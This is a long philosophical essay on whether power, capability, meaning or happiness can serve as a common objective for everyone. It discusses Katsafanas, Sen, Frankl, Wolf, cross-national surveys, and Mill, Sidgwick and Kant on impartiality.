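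### A universal standard from the nature of action

Katsafanas uses the will to power to argue for a standard that applies to everyone. His argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that we can work out what people have reason to do from what it is to act. Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, illustrates the idea with chess. Anyone playing chess aims at checkmate, and so has a reason to make moves that lead to it. A player can quit the game, but nobody can stop acting while still making choices. So if all actions share an aim, that aim gives everyone a reason they can't escape by changing their hobbies or character.

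The argument in Katsafanas's essay runs as follows.

1. If you aim at something, you have some reason to achieve it.
2. Every action aims at power, which means encountering and overcoming resistance.
3. So whenever you act, you have some reason to seek power.
4. You can revise your other aims and values, but you can't give up this one.
5. So if another value conflicts with power, the only way to remove the conflict is to change the other value.

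The first premise is fairly modest, because other reasons can outweigh the one it describes. Someone who aims to reach the office in ten minutes may have some reason to drive at ninety miles an hour, but a much stronger reason not to.

The second premise is far bolder. Katsafanas supports it with Nietzsche's account of drives. Many desires are for a particular result and end when we get it. A drive is a disposition towards a kind of activity, so an aggressive drive moves someone to fight rather than to bring about a particular outcome. To keep up the activity, the person needs some resistance to push against. If drives motivate everything we do, then everything we do aims at resistance. Katsafanas admits that this is a big claim, but he doesn't say that people are aware of the aim or that it is strong. He thinks it has only a minor influence on most actions, and matters because it is always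 present.

His example of a conflict is a man who values complacency. The man believes that he should be content with what he has and that he has reason to avoid challenges. But each time he acts he also aims at a challenge, so he is committed to two contradictory claims about what to do. Since he can stop valuing complacency but can't stop aiming at power, he has to give up valuing complacency.

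Like Kant's formula of universal law, this standard mostly tests the values people already have and supplies few new ones. Katsafanas acknowledges that nobody could derive a ban on lying or murder from it, and that both acts may be quite good ways of willing power.

### Does every action aim at power?

Everyday actions are a problem for the second premise. Huddleston is very short-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he doesn't have to hunt for them. He doesn't hope to find the coffee machine broken for the challenge of mending it. Later he may set the rowing machine at the gym to a higher resistance, and then he does want an obstacle. The theory says he wants an obstacle in all these cases, but he seems to want one only at the gym.

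According to Robertson, Katsafanas replies that even someone slumped in front of a bad sitcom meets a little resistance, because the viewer has to follow the programme, hold himself up on the sofa and resist the urge to do something else. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the viewer is *aiming* at the resistance. Huddleston observes that every action also uses some energy, and nobody concludes that using energy is the purpose of all action.

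Katsafanas can also say that a small action belongs to a larger one that aims at power, as moving a pen belongs to writing a difficult paper. Silk argues that this reply makes the claim too easy to defend, in a 2013 review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, the book in which Katsafanas develops the theory. Everyone presumably aims to overcome something in the course of a life, and every action is part of living that life. By this reasoning, drinking iced tea in the sun aims at power because the drinker once wanted to pass an exam. The objection looks decisive against the claim that every action aims at power. Psychological hedonists face the same difficulty when they find a hidden pleasure behind every action.

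### Does the aim give anyone a reason?

Even granting the second premise, Huddleston questions the first by imagining misguided economists who spray a potion into the air. Everyone who breathes it aims in every action to satisfy as many of their own preferences as possible, and can't aim at anything else. If an inescapable aim settles what people should do, the economists have changed what everyone should do by drugging them. If it doesn't, we need some other reason to pursue power besides the fact that we all aim at it. Katsafanas could reply that the potion creates a reason, though perhaps a weak one, but then the aim of power might create only a weak reason too.

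Robertson finds an ambiguity in the word "success" that helps explain why the first premise looks harmless. A standard of success may state only what it takes to achieve an aim, or it may state what it takes to do well. If acting means overcoming resistance, then someone who overcomes resistance has succeeded in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that she acted well or had any reason to do what she did. Similarly, a safe-breaker who opens the safe has met his standard of success without necessarily acting well.

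He also raises an objection that constitutivists call the "schmagency" problem. Ann moves her knight diagonally, and Bob tells her that she isn't playing chess. She answers that he can call it "schmess", because this is the game she wants to play. Someone could likewise decide not to "act" in Katsafanas's sense, and instead do something similar that doesn't aim at power. Katsafanas replies that this decision would itself be an action, and so would aim at power. The reply is good if his account of action is right. Robertson finds it inconclusive, partly because people do many things without reflecting on them.

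### How much power, and for what?

If sitting upright on a sofa counts as overcoming resistance, even a very lazy life partly fulfils the aim. A defender of the theory therefore has to explain why anyone should try to overcome more.

Katsafanas argues in his book that people who act also aim to approve of their actions in full knowledge of what caused them. He thinks the will to power is among the causes of every action, so they have to approve of it too. He also thinks they can't approve of an aim and decline to pursue it fully. Silk doubts both steps. A woman may approve of something she did out of resentment and still disapprove of the resentment. People can also approve of earning money without approving of earning as much as they can.

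Katsafanas's other argument depends on counting reasons. Suppose someone could spend each of the next hundred evenings working on a hard philosophical problem or watching television. On some evenings he is tired, which gives him a reason to watch television. But the will to power gives him a reason to work every evening, so in the long run he will usually have more reasons to work. Robertson replies that, by Katsafanas's own account, television also involves a little resistance, so the will to power gives the person reasons to watch it too. He argues that once we include all such reasons, there are equal numbers on both sides. Counting also gives every reason the same weight, which is hard to accept when one reason is a neighbour's desperate need and another is an unfinished game of chess.

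The rule that conflicting values must give way has a further problem. Silk points out that holding your hand in a fire would involve a lot of resistance, so the will to power gives you some reason to do it. Your wish to stay alive and unhurt gives you a reason not to. The two conflict by Katsafanas's definition, so you should apparently give up the wish. But he also wants to say that such wishes can outweigh the will to power. Silk suggests rejecting a value only if it conflicts with power often enough. This seems workable, though someone would have to say how often is enough.

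Cruel people who enjoy a challenge are the most serious problem for the theory. Robertson describes Fred, a serial killer who values killing, approves of his life, and overcomes a lot of resistance in planning his crimes and avoiding the police. The theory seems to imply that he should carry on. A defender might reply that prison would limit his opportunities, but then the case against murder depends on his chances of getting caught. Katsafanas can point to better values, such as care for other people, that would outweigh Fred's reasons. But Fred doesn't hold those values, and the theory gives him no reason to adopt them. A critic of conventional morality might accept this result, but anyone looking for a rule that applies to everybody should not.

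Nietzsche would probably have been surprised that his work supplied such a rule. In *Daybreak* he says that an individual's happiness springs from laws of his own that others don't know, so outside advice only gets in the way. In *The Gay Science* he denies that there is such a thing as health in itself, because what is healthy for one person can be the opposite for another. Katsafanas's version allows for this to some extent, since the same standard gives different results for people with different values. Even so, Huddleston doubts that Nietzsche meant to explain every action by the will to power, or to rest his whole criticism of morality on it. He thinks power was one of several things Nietzsche valued, and one that the Christian tradition had wrongly disparaged.

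### Can everyone have more at once?

Everyone could overcome more resistance at the same time, since there are always harder mountains and harder equations. But overcoming resistance would be an odd thing to increase for everyone. A charity that drills a well removes an obstacle that a woman used to overcome every morning by carrying water for miles. A defender of the theory can reply that she will now have time for challenges she finds more worthwhile, and this is surely right, but the defender is then assuming that something besides the amount of resistance makes some challenges better than others.

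Power over others is harder to share. Voting gives an exact example, because Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik worked out how to measure voting power in 1954. In their measure, the members of a committee join a coalition one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the number needed to win, called the quota. A member's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

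Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and the quota is 51. They can join in six orders. When A joins first, the second to join is pivotal, which is B in one order and C in the other. In the other four orders A is pivotal, because B and C have only 50 votes between them. So A's power is 4/6, or 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

Now suppose A gives one vote to C, so that the votes are 49, 49 and 2. Any two members can now win together, so each has a power of 1/3. A has lost as much power as B and C together have gained, because every order has exactly one pivotal member and the shares always add up to 1. No reform of the committee could therefore give all three members a larger share.

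The index measures shares, though, and everyone can gain some kind of power while their shares stay the same. Suppose three members with one vote each move from unanimity to majority rule. Their shares are 1/3 before and after. But if the other two vote for or against at random, each member's chance of casting a deciding vote rises from 1/4 to 1/2, although each also loses a veto. A committee can also gain authority over more decisions. So the arithmetic doesn't prove that all power is a fixed quantity. It applies most clearly when people want more say than others, which they can't all have.

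Outside committees, two people can each gain power over the other. A couple might agree that neither may spend more than £100 without the other's consent. Each then has some power over the other's spending but less power to act than before.

### What people want from power

This rivalry will be hard to avoid if people want to control others, but psychologists have some evidence that most people want autonomy instead, meaning freedom from other people's influence. A powerful position can give someone both autonomy and influence over others. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), by Joris Lammers and colleagues, reports nine studies in which gaining autonomy satisfied people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. This suggests that an employee who hopes for promotion may mainly want to be free of a boss.

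In *Power and Choice* (2011), Ena Inesi and colleagues found that power and choice can partly replace each other. In one experiment, people who imagined being in a powerless position were willing to go further, or wait longer, to reach a shop with fifteen options instead of three. Inesi and colleagues attribute this to a need for control over one's own life, which either power or choice can meet.

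These findings count against assuming that everyone who seeks office wants to dominate others. A minority still might, since an average can hide them, and they may be the most eager for power. The findings also don't show that autonomy is good in itself, since people might want it only because taking orders makes them miserable.

### Power to act and Sen's capabilities

Amartya Sen has developed the idea of power to act in detail. He uses the word "functionings" for the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in the life of a town. A person's capability is the range of functionings really open to her. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Equal incomes don't guarantee equal capability either, because a man who uses a wheelchair may need more money than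 his neighbour to get around the same town.

This approach deals well with the case of the girl who stopped wanting an education because her family wouldn't send her to school. An account of her capabilities will show that she can't read, even if she no longer wants to learn.

People can often gain capabilities together. When one villager learns to read, the others lose nothing, and her friends now have somebody to write to. A vaccination protects the neighbours as well as the child who gets it. But some capabilities can't be used by everyone at once. G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key, which will let out only the person who uses it. Each of them is able to leave if none of the others tries to, but they can't all leave. Places at a famous university are limited in a similar way. Assessing people's capabilities one at a time can therefore exaggerate what all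 of them could do together.

It is less clear whether capability is good in itself. Sen thinks choosing has some value of its own, and the difference between fasting and starving supports him. But a man with every opportunity may be too depressed to take any of them, and his life is not going well. Sen also recognises that people may use their freedom for things other than their own well-being, as when a doctor leaves a comfortable practice to work in a war zone. Capability is therefore more convincing as an account of what a government should provide than of what makes a life good. Martha Nussbaum, for example, wants governments to secure ten central capabilities for everyone and to leave people free not to use them.

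"More capability for everyone" also isn't yet a single objective. Sen has declined to fix one list for all purposes and prefers that people decide through public discussion which capabilities matter most where they live. Nussbaum's ten capabilities have no common unit, so a town that can afford either a bus route or a library still has to decide how many new readers are worth one person who can now get to work.

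## Meaning as the good, and what people in different countries say they want

Viktor Frankl thought a typical complaint of his time was having every opportunity but no idea what to do with any of them. He wrote that people, unlike other animals, don't know by instinct what they must do, and no longer learn from tradition what they should do. As a result, many either copy others or obey them. He called the emptiness they feel the "existential vacuum".

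### Frankl's theory

Frankl thought that people mainly want a purpose outside themselves, such as someone to love or a piece of work to finish. Pleasure is a by-product of pursuing such a purpose. A man who loves his wife enjoys her company, but he would probably enjoy it less if enjoyment were all he wanted from her. Power is a means, because money and rank can help someone pursue a purpose. On this theory, people who chase pleasure or power for its own sake have usually failed to find meaning.

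The claim about pleasure resembles Butler's paradox of hedonism, and a hedonist can answer it in the same way.

*Viktor Frankl's Search for Meaning* (Pytell, 2015) lists the three ways Frankl thought people could find meaning. They can make or do something, experience something (above all, love), or take an attitude towards a fate they can't change. Frankl's best-known example of the last is an elderly doctor who was still grieving for his wife two years after her death. Frankl asked what would have happened if the doctor had died first. The doctor said she would have suffered terribly, and Frankl pointed out that the doctor had spared her this by surviving her. The loss was the same, but the doctor could now see his grief as something he bore for her sake.

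### What Frankl offered as evidence

In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Frankl cites as part of his evidence a French poll in which 89 per cent of people agreed that we need something to live for, and 61 per cent said there was something or someone they would be ready to die for. He got almost the same result from patients and staff at his hospital in Vienna. But these polls don't show that meaning is people's main motive, because it is easy to agree that people need something to live for, and even someone who lives for pleasure, such as going dancing on Saturday nights, could agree.

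Frankl's more famous evidence came from his imprisonment in four concentration camps, where he said he had seen how far people can resist even the worst conditions. He thought that prisoners with a task to finish or a person to return to were better able to endure, though he also wrote that the best of the prisoners did not return. He could not systematically compare prisoners who had such a purpose with those who did not, and most of those who could have contradicted him were dead.

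Historians have questioned how much Frankl learned in the camps. His publisher's biographical note says he spent three years in "Auschwitz, Dachau, and other concentration camps". According to Pytell, he spent two years in the Theresienstadt ghetto, three days in a holding area at Auschwitz, and nearly seven months in two sub-camps of Dachau. Three days wasn't long enough to learn who survived Auschwitz and why, though this doesn't make what he went through any less terrible. He had also worked out his theory, logotherapy, before he was imprisoned. By the early 1930s he was already advising unhappy young people to find a "mission". He never hid this, but it means he interpreted the camps through a theory he already believed.

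The literary scholar Lawrence Langer objected that Frankl turned the Holocaust into a story of spiritual heroism and ignored the possibility that for thousands of prisoners death seemed preferable to life. The psychologist Rollo May called logotherapy "authoritarian". May's criticism seems partly unfair, since Frankl insisted that a psychiatrist can show a patient *that* life has a meaning but not *what* the meaning is.

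Two of Frankl's own stories fit his theory less well than he may have thought. In one of the camps, he saw the body of a woman who had killed herself, and among her belongings was a scrap of paper with the message that courage is more powerful than fate. Years later, a woman rang him at three in the morning to say she was going to kill herself, and he spent half an hour arguing against it. She told him afterwards that none of his arguments had impressed her, and that she had stayed alive because he had listened patiently in the middle of the night. Frankl took the first story to show that wisdom needs a human touch. Both could equally suggest that company matters more than convictions about meaning, though he could answer that the caller had found something that made the world worth living in.

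### Was he fair to Freud and Adler?

Frankl called Freud's pleasure principle the "will to pleasure". The name fits Freud's early work fairly well, although the principle is largely about getting rid of tension. It fits his later work badly, because in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920) Freud argued that a search for pleasure can't explain some behaviour, such as reliving a trauma in dreams, and went on to propose a death drive.

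"Will to power" is also an unfair description of Adler's later theory, whose ideal of caring about others is close to Frankl's view that people need something beyond themselves. Frankl belonged to Adler's circle in the 1920s, so he knew the theory well, but founders of new schools often exaggerate their differences from the old ones.

### The contented Sisyphus

Frankl says little about what would make a purpose meaningful, and philosophers have argued about this using the myth of Sisyphus. The gods condemn him to push a stone up a hill for ever, and each time he reaches the top it rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagines the gods taking pity on Sisyphus and injecting him with a substance that makes him want nothing more than to roll stones, so that he gets to do what he loves for eternity. Taylor also imagines that the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds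 a beautiful temple out of them.

Taylor's account is subjective, because he thinks that a life gets its meaning from the person's own will. The injection is therefore enough to make a life meaningful. On an objective account, a life is meaningful if it achieves something worthwhile, whatever the person feels about it. Susan Wolf combines the two accounts in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She thinks that a life has meaning when someone loves things that are worth loving and engages with them in a positive way.

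| What Sisyphus does | Subjective account | Objective account | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls one stone for ever and hates it | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| Rolls one stone for ever and loves it | Meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| Builds the temple and hates it | No meaning | Meaning | No meaning |
| Builds the temple and loves it | Meaning | Meaning | Meaning |

Most people will find it hard to believe that an injection could make endless stone-rolling meaningful. Taylor could reply that our own lives look similar from a distance, since each generation works to raise another that will do the same. The purely objective account is hard to accept in the case of a nurse who saves hundreds of lives but is bored throughout. Her work was clearly worth doing, but it sounds odd to tell her that her life has been deeply meaningful. Wolf's account avoids both problems, but it needs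 a standard of what is worth loving, and she admits she doesn't have a theory of this.

### Is meaning part of well-being?

Two examples support Heathwood's view that meaning and well-being are separate values. A dissident who dies in prison for a good cause may have had a very meaningful life, but few people would say that it went well *for him*. Because millions of people love Van Gogh's paintings, it is natural to say that his life turned out to be more meaningful than he knew, but much less natural to say that he became better off after his death.

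On the other side, a man who retires after forty comfortable years and decides that none of it was worth doing seems to have missed something that would have been good for him. A hedonist will say that the only bad thing is how miserable he now feels. But some people would pity him even if he never had the thought and died content, and they have a reason to put meaning on an objective list. Wolf's position has shifted. In a 1997 essay she treated meaningful activity as part of a person's own good, but her 2010 book emphasises that people often act out of love for something, a motive that is neither self-interest nor moral duty.

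The dissident's case counts against treating meaning as the *only* thing that is good for people, because then his would have been one of the best lives anybody could have. It doesn't prove that meaning is separate from well-being. Meaning may have been good for him, and prison so bad that his life still went badly overall.

### What goes with a sense of meaning

Psychologists usually leave these disputes aside and ask people whether their lives feel meaningful. Roy Baumeister and colleagues, in *Some Key Differences Between a Happy Life and a Meaningful Life* (2013), surveyed nearly 400 American adults. People who rated their lives as happy mostly rated them as meaningful too, so the researchers held each rating constant to see what correlated with the other. Getting what one needs and wants correlated with happiness but had little to do with meaning. Giving to others correlated with meaning,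 and taking from them with happiness. People who reported more worry and stress rated their lives as more meaningful but less happy.

Holding meaning constant removes much of what makes people happy, so a pattern in what remains may not describe anyone's happiness as a whole. We also can't tell from the survey whether worry comes from having a meaningful life or helps to make life feel meaningful.

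Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, asked 158 students at the University of Virginia and 435 other American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. Happiness, satisfaction and a lack of regret were the best signs of a happy life in both groups, and hope and passion were the best signs of a meaningful one. Among the students, those two emotions alone accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in how meaningful their lives felt.

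Oishi and Cha also measured "psychological richness", the extent to which a life is full of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's outlook. Delight or thrill was associated with a richer life, and so was grief. The association with grief was tiny among the students, but it appeared consistently when the researchers reran the analysis on different subsamples. If it is real, it suggests that people can value a life partly for experiences that a hedonist would count against it.

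### Meaning in rich and poor countries

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), Oishi and Diener used the Gallup World Poll to compare 132 countries. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion accounted for part of the difference, even after the researchers allowed for education, birth rates and individualism.

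A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, says that people lose their sense of meaning as their country becomes richer and religion becomes less central. That may be true, but comparing rich and poor countries in the same period doesn't show how a country changes as it gets richer.

*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven, 2023) collects 171 findings from 75 studies. People who saw more meaning in their lives tended to be more satisfied with them, while searching for meaning had little connection with satisfaction. Across countries, the correlation between meaning and satisfaction was negative. Sameer and colleagues conclude that people have no innate need for meaning. If they did, meeting that need should go with greater satisfaction everywhere.

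The reversal between countries is weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose that people in both a rich and a poor country are one point more satisfied if they have a purpose:

| | Share with a purpose | Satisfaction with a purpose | Satisfaction without one | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 60% | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Poor country | 95% | 5 | 4 | 4.95 |

The country with more purpose is less satisfied, even though purpose goes with satisfaction in both. Poverty could explain the whole reversal.

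The positive correlation among individuals is also less reliable than it looks. Some questionnaires about meaning include items on despair or suicidal thoughts, so they partly measure unhappiness. Also, 47 of the 75 studies come from a single publication, a survey of 15-year-old pupils.

### Happy, meaningful or rich?

In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked 3,728 people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life if they could have only one. The countries were Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Korea, Norway, Portugal, Singapore and the United States. The happy life was the most popular choice in every country. Scientific American reports that 49.7 to 69.9 per cent chose it, depending on the country, while 14.2 to 38.5 per cent chose the meaningful life. Roughly 7 to 17 per cent chose the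 psychologically rich life, which Quartz reports was most popular in Germany and least popular in Singapore.

The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have been different if they could undo it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. So more people seem to value richness than would choose it above everything else.

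A forced choice shows which life people put first but not by how much. Someone who picks the happy life might still give up a lot of happiness to avoid a meaningless one. Ratings help show the size of the gap. In *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022) asked 707 Swedes to rate the importance of each kind of life out of 10. Happiness averaged 7.68, only slightly above meaning at 7.36, and richness averaged 6.46. A fourth item, which covered economic security, health and the opportunity to do what one wants, had the highest average, 8.24. That item is close to the power to act that Sen describes. But the respondents had answered advertisements on Facebook, so they may not be typical even of Swedes.

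The wording of the descriptions matters too. Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen described the happy life as "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable", using adjectives from Oishi's research. People who value stability might rate that life highly without caring much about pleasure. In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan adds that when Oishi's team asked people to describe their ideal life in their own words, they mentioned things like family, work, money and peace. Richness mostly came up once the researchers offered a checklist that included it.

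### Do people want as much happiness as possible?

Choosing a happy life over other lives is different from wanting the happiest life possible. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that people have the second aim mainly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reanalysed two surveys, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and the other of 12,819 people in 49.

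In the larger survey, 97 per cent of people gave an ideal that was at least "a little happy", but only about 15 per cent chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but didn't want to be any happier. Ideals were higher in countries that scored higher on the five WEIRD characteristics. With both surveys combined, the correlation was 0.51 after the researchers allowed for how satisfied people in each country actually were. Latin Americans were about as satisfied as people in north-western Europe tend to be, but had lower ideals.

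Krys and colleagues connect these results with traditions in which people are wary of happiness. In Buddhist teaching, endlessly pursuing happiness leads to frustration and to neglecting others, and some Japanese people worry that their happiness will trouble those around them.

There are other possible explanations. People in some cultures avoid the ends of any scale, which would make their ideals look modest. Controlling for people's actual satisfaction should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The question was also indirect, because people had to say how "the ideal or perfect person" would respond to statements about satisfaction with life. Someone might think that a perfect person would be too humble, or too keen on self-improvement, to claim complete satisfaction. This would be a view about good character, and it needn't imply that more happiness would be bad for anyone.

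Even if the surveys are right about what people want, a hedonist and a desire theorist would draw different conclusions. Suppose a woman wants a happiness of 7 out of 9 and has it. A hedonist thinks raising it to 9 would make her better off, while a desire theorist can say it would do her no good and might even frustrate her.

### What stated ideals can show

Surveys like these are good evidence against the claim that everybody seeks only happiness. A government can also use them to learn what goals its citizens would accept.

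Survey answers can't settle what is good for people without a further premise, and a desire theory is the obvious one. But most desire theorists would want more evidence than an answer on a questionnaire. They might ask whether the person had this ideal before the researcher mentioned it, and whether they would still hold it if they knew more about what such a life is like. A student who has never been responsible for anybody may not know what she is choosing when she picks a meaningful life over a happy one.

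People's reports about their actual lives are also imperfect. Ponocny, Weismayer and colleagues (2015), in *Are Most People Happy*, compared the scores that people in Austria gave their lives with what they said in 500 long interviews. Many people with high or very high scores described serious limits on how much they enjoyed their lives. A similar study of meaning might find people who give their lives a 9 for purpose but struggle to say what that purpose is. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* describes the Global Flourishing Study, which asked 202,898 people in 22 countries whether they understand their purpose in life. Finding out whether that purpose is good would require another question.

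### Is meaning universal?

Almost everyone may want some purpose, but most people in the nine-country study put happiness first, which counts against Frankl's claim that meaning is the primary motive. Frankl could reply that people often don't know what motivates them, but then he couldn't use polls to support his claim either.

Meaning is also unlikely to be the only thing that is good for everyone. A newborn has no purpose but can clearly be well or badly off. Adults who never think about their purpose may also do well. A defender of meaning can reply that a farmer who loves her children and her land has a meaningful life even if she never describes it that way. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how a newborn can be well or badly off.

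One person can usually find more meaning without leaving less for others. A man who finds a purpose in restoring a canal doesn't stop his neighbour from finding one in her choir, and they may even help each other. But purposes can conflict. Two armies may both find great meaning in fighting for the same valley, and each can succeed only if the other fails.

Destructive causes are a more serious problem. A suicide bomber may have more hope, passion and sense of mission than anyone he kills, and would probably score high on a questionnaire about meaning. On Taylor's account, his life really is meaningful. Someone who wants to increase meaning for everyone would then have a reason to welcome his conversion to the cause, even if the victims' suffering outweighed that reason.

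An objectivist or Wolf can say that the bomber is wrong to feel that his life has meaning, because his cause isn't worth serving. But then we can't learn how much meaning people's lives have from their own reports, so the surveys measure at most half of it. Somebody also has to decide which purposes are worthwhile, and a standard that excludes the bomber might also exclude a hermit or a stamp collector. Frankl thought that people discover meaning rather than invent it, but he left each person to discover it. In 1937, writing in a journal edited under Nazi control, he argued that a therapist must not decide what a patient's responsibilities are.

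The objectivist also needs something besides meaning to be valuable. Nursing is worthwhile because it relieves pain and helps people recover. If meaning were the only thing good for anyone, a nurse could benefit her patients only by helping them find worthwhile purposes, and those purposes would have to benefit other people in the same way, and so on without end. The objectivist can stop the regress by saying that the relief of pain, knowledge or beauty is good in itself, but then meaning depends on other goods.

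Everyone may need a purpose without needing the same one. Frankl wrote of "ten thousand commandments" arising from the ten thousand situations in a person's life. A town council could try to help all its residents find a purpose, perhaps by giving them more free time or a place to meet, but it would still have to choose between them when their purposes conflicted, as when a canal restorer and a choir both wanted the only hall on the same evening.

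## From each person's good to one objective for everyone

Suppose a town council could show that one thing, such as pleasure or meaning, was good for each of its residents. It would still need a reason to promote that thing for all of them. Several philosophers have tried to give one, and the best-known attempt is only a few pages long.

### Mill's proof

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain.

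1. The only proof that something is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. So the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and whatever has become a part of it.
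6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by how far it promotes happiness.

Critics have mocked Mill's comparison between "visible" and "desirable". "Visible" means that people can see a thing, but "desirable" here means that they ought to desire it, and people desire plenty of things that they shouldn't. The comparison is easier to defend if desire only supports a claim about what is good, without guaranteeing it, as a witness's memory can support a claim about a crime. Mill warns early in the book that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, and he offers only considerations that might persuade a reasonable person. If nobody had ever wanted happiness, it would be hard to convince anyone that it was worth having.

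The move from each person's happiness to everyone's is a bigger problem. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, points out that if A desires A's happiness and B desires B's, it doesn't follow that anybody desires the happiness of both. A crowd can't have a desire that none of its members has. Each football fan wants a particular team to win the league, but none wants all the teams to win it. So even if people's desires show what is desirable, Mill has not shown that the general happiness is desirable.

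The best defence comes from Mill himself. In a letter of 1868 he explained that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good too, not that each person's happiness is a good to every other person. Read this way, Mill isn't confusing what is good for each person with what is good for all of them together. If a warm flat is good for each of fifty tenants, then a warm building is good for the tenants as a group.

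But it doesn't follow that any tenant has a reason to pay for a neighbour's radiator. Mill wanted a rule for how each person should act, so he needs A's happiness to count as a reason for B. A defender could say that Mill assumed morality is impartial and asked only what an impartial person should promote. That may well be true, but then his proof relies on impartiality without giving anyone a reason to accept it.

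Mill's claim that people desire only happiness also has problems. He knew that people want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sakes. A miser starts by wanting money for what it will buy, and ends by wanting it more than anything he could buy with it. Mill explained this by saying that money had become part of the miser's happiness. He also held that people can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. He called this a question of fact, and the research on wanting and liking now counts heavily against him. He allowed that people may keep doing from habit what they no longer desire, but habit doesn't explain all of addiction.

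### Sidgwick's appeal to impartiality

Sidgwick thought that only a self-evident principle could fill the gap in Mill's argument. He reached one by comparing different people with different times in one person's life. A toothache next year will be as bad as the same toothache today, so its date alone is no reason to care about it less, although we may be less certain that it will happen. Likewise, he argued, one person's good is no more important from "the point of view of the Universe" than the equal good of anyone else, and a rational being should aim at good in general, not merely at one part of it. He concluded that each of us should care about another person's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller, or we know less about it or are less able to bring it about.

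These exceptions allow much ordinary partiality. A father usually knows his daughter's needs better than a stranger's, and he is there to meet them. Sidgwick thought that even someone who aimed at the good of all should mostly look after a limited number of people.

The principle of impartiality doesn't depend on hedonism. Sidgwick argued separately that good is happiness, and someone who thinks good is fulfilled desire or meaning can accept the same principle. The principle would turn almost any account of well-being into a common objective, though it would be of little use with a good such as a larger share of the votes, which one person can gain only if other people's shares shrink.

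Sidgwick admitted that his argument works only on some egoists. If an egoist says that her happiness is good, full stop, or that nature designed her to pursue it, he can ask why it matters more than someone else's equal happiness. If she says only that her own happiness is the ultimate end *for her*, he has no answer. He thought the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental, and he couldn't see how to prove that she is wrong to base her life on that difference.

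Sidgwick noticed that an egoist's question can be turned on her. If she asks why she should give up her own happiness for other people's, someone can ask why she should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. David Hume thought that the self is only a series of connected experiences. If he was right, it is unclear why she should care more about her own later experiences than about a stranger's. Sidgwick didn't pursue the question, because people don't ordinarily think they need a reason to look after their own interests. Parfit pursued it at length in *Reasons and Persons*.

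Another way to answer an egoist is to show her that helping others is in her own interest. Sidgwick agreed that selfish people miss a great deal of happiness. But duty may require someone to risk his life for strangers, or to work alone for a result he will never see, and the pleasures of sympathy won't always make up for it. Sidgwick could not show from experience that duty and self-interest always coincide. He therefore held that it is reasonable to sacrifice one's own happiness for the greater happiness of others, but equally reasonable to make it one's ultimate end. He called this the "Dualism of the Practical Reason".

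The admission matters more for individuals than for institutions. Even if each resident can coherently hold that only his own happiness is an end for him, a council that claims to act for all the residents can't take a similar position, so it has a reason to be impartial.

### Kant on happiness and Milan

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant was surprised that intelligent people had tried to get a moral law from the fact that everyone wants to be happy. One of his objections is that "happiness" is too indefinite, because it is a general name for whatever satisfies a person, which differs between people and changes with a person's needs. People are also bad at predicting what will make them happy. Someone who wishes for riches may get worry and envy along with them, and a long life may turn out to be miserable. Kant adds that even if everyone enjoyed the same things, this would be an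 accident and could not support a moral law, which has to hold for every rational being whatever they enjoy.

A utilitarian can accept most of this, since one aim can call for different things for different people. Kant himself says that a man who wants only enjoyment does not care where it comes from, just as a man who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand. But nobody can follow an instruction to increase enjoyment without some way to tell who is enjoying what, so Kant's objection does make the problem of measurement harder to avoid.

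Kant's other objection is that wanting the same thing can make people enemies. He quotes a pledge by King Francis I of France that whatever his brother, the Emperor Charles V, wished, he wished too, when both wanted Milan. Kant argues that if each person makes his own happiness his principle, the result will be conflict, because although everyone's aim is called happiness, each person seeks his own.

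The example doesn't count against Sidgwick. If each ruler had cared equally about everyone involved, including the people of Milan, both would have asked who ought to govern the city. They might have disagreed about the answer, but they would have had the same objective.

Kant also thought we have a duty to promote other people's happiness. He argued that my wish for my own happiness can become a law only if I extend it to include the happiness of others. The duty comes from the demand for universality in his formula of universal law, not from any desire to see others happy, which some people lack. Sidgwick accepted much of the conclusion but found Kant's arguments for it unconvincing, because a fiercely independent man might sincerely be willing to live in a world where nobody helped anybody.

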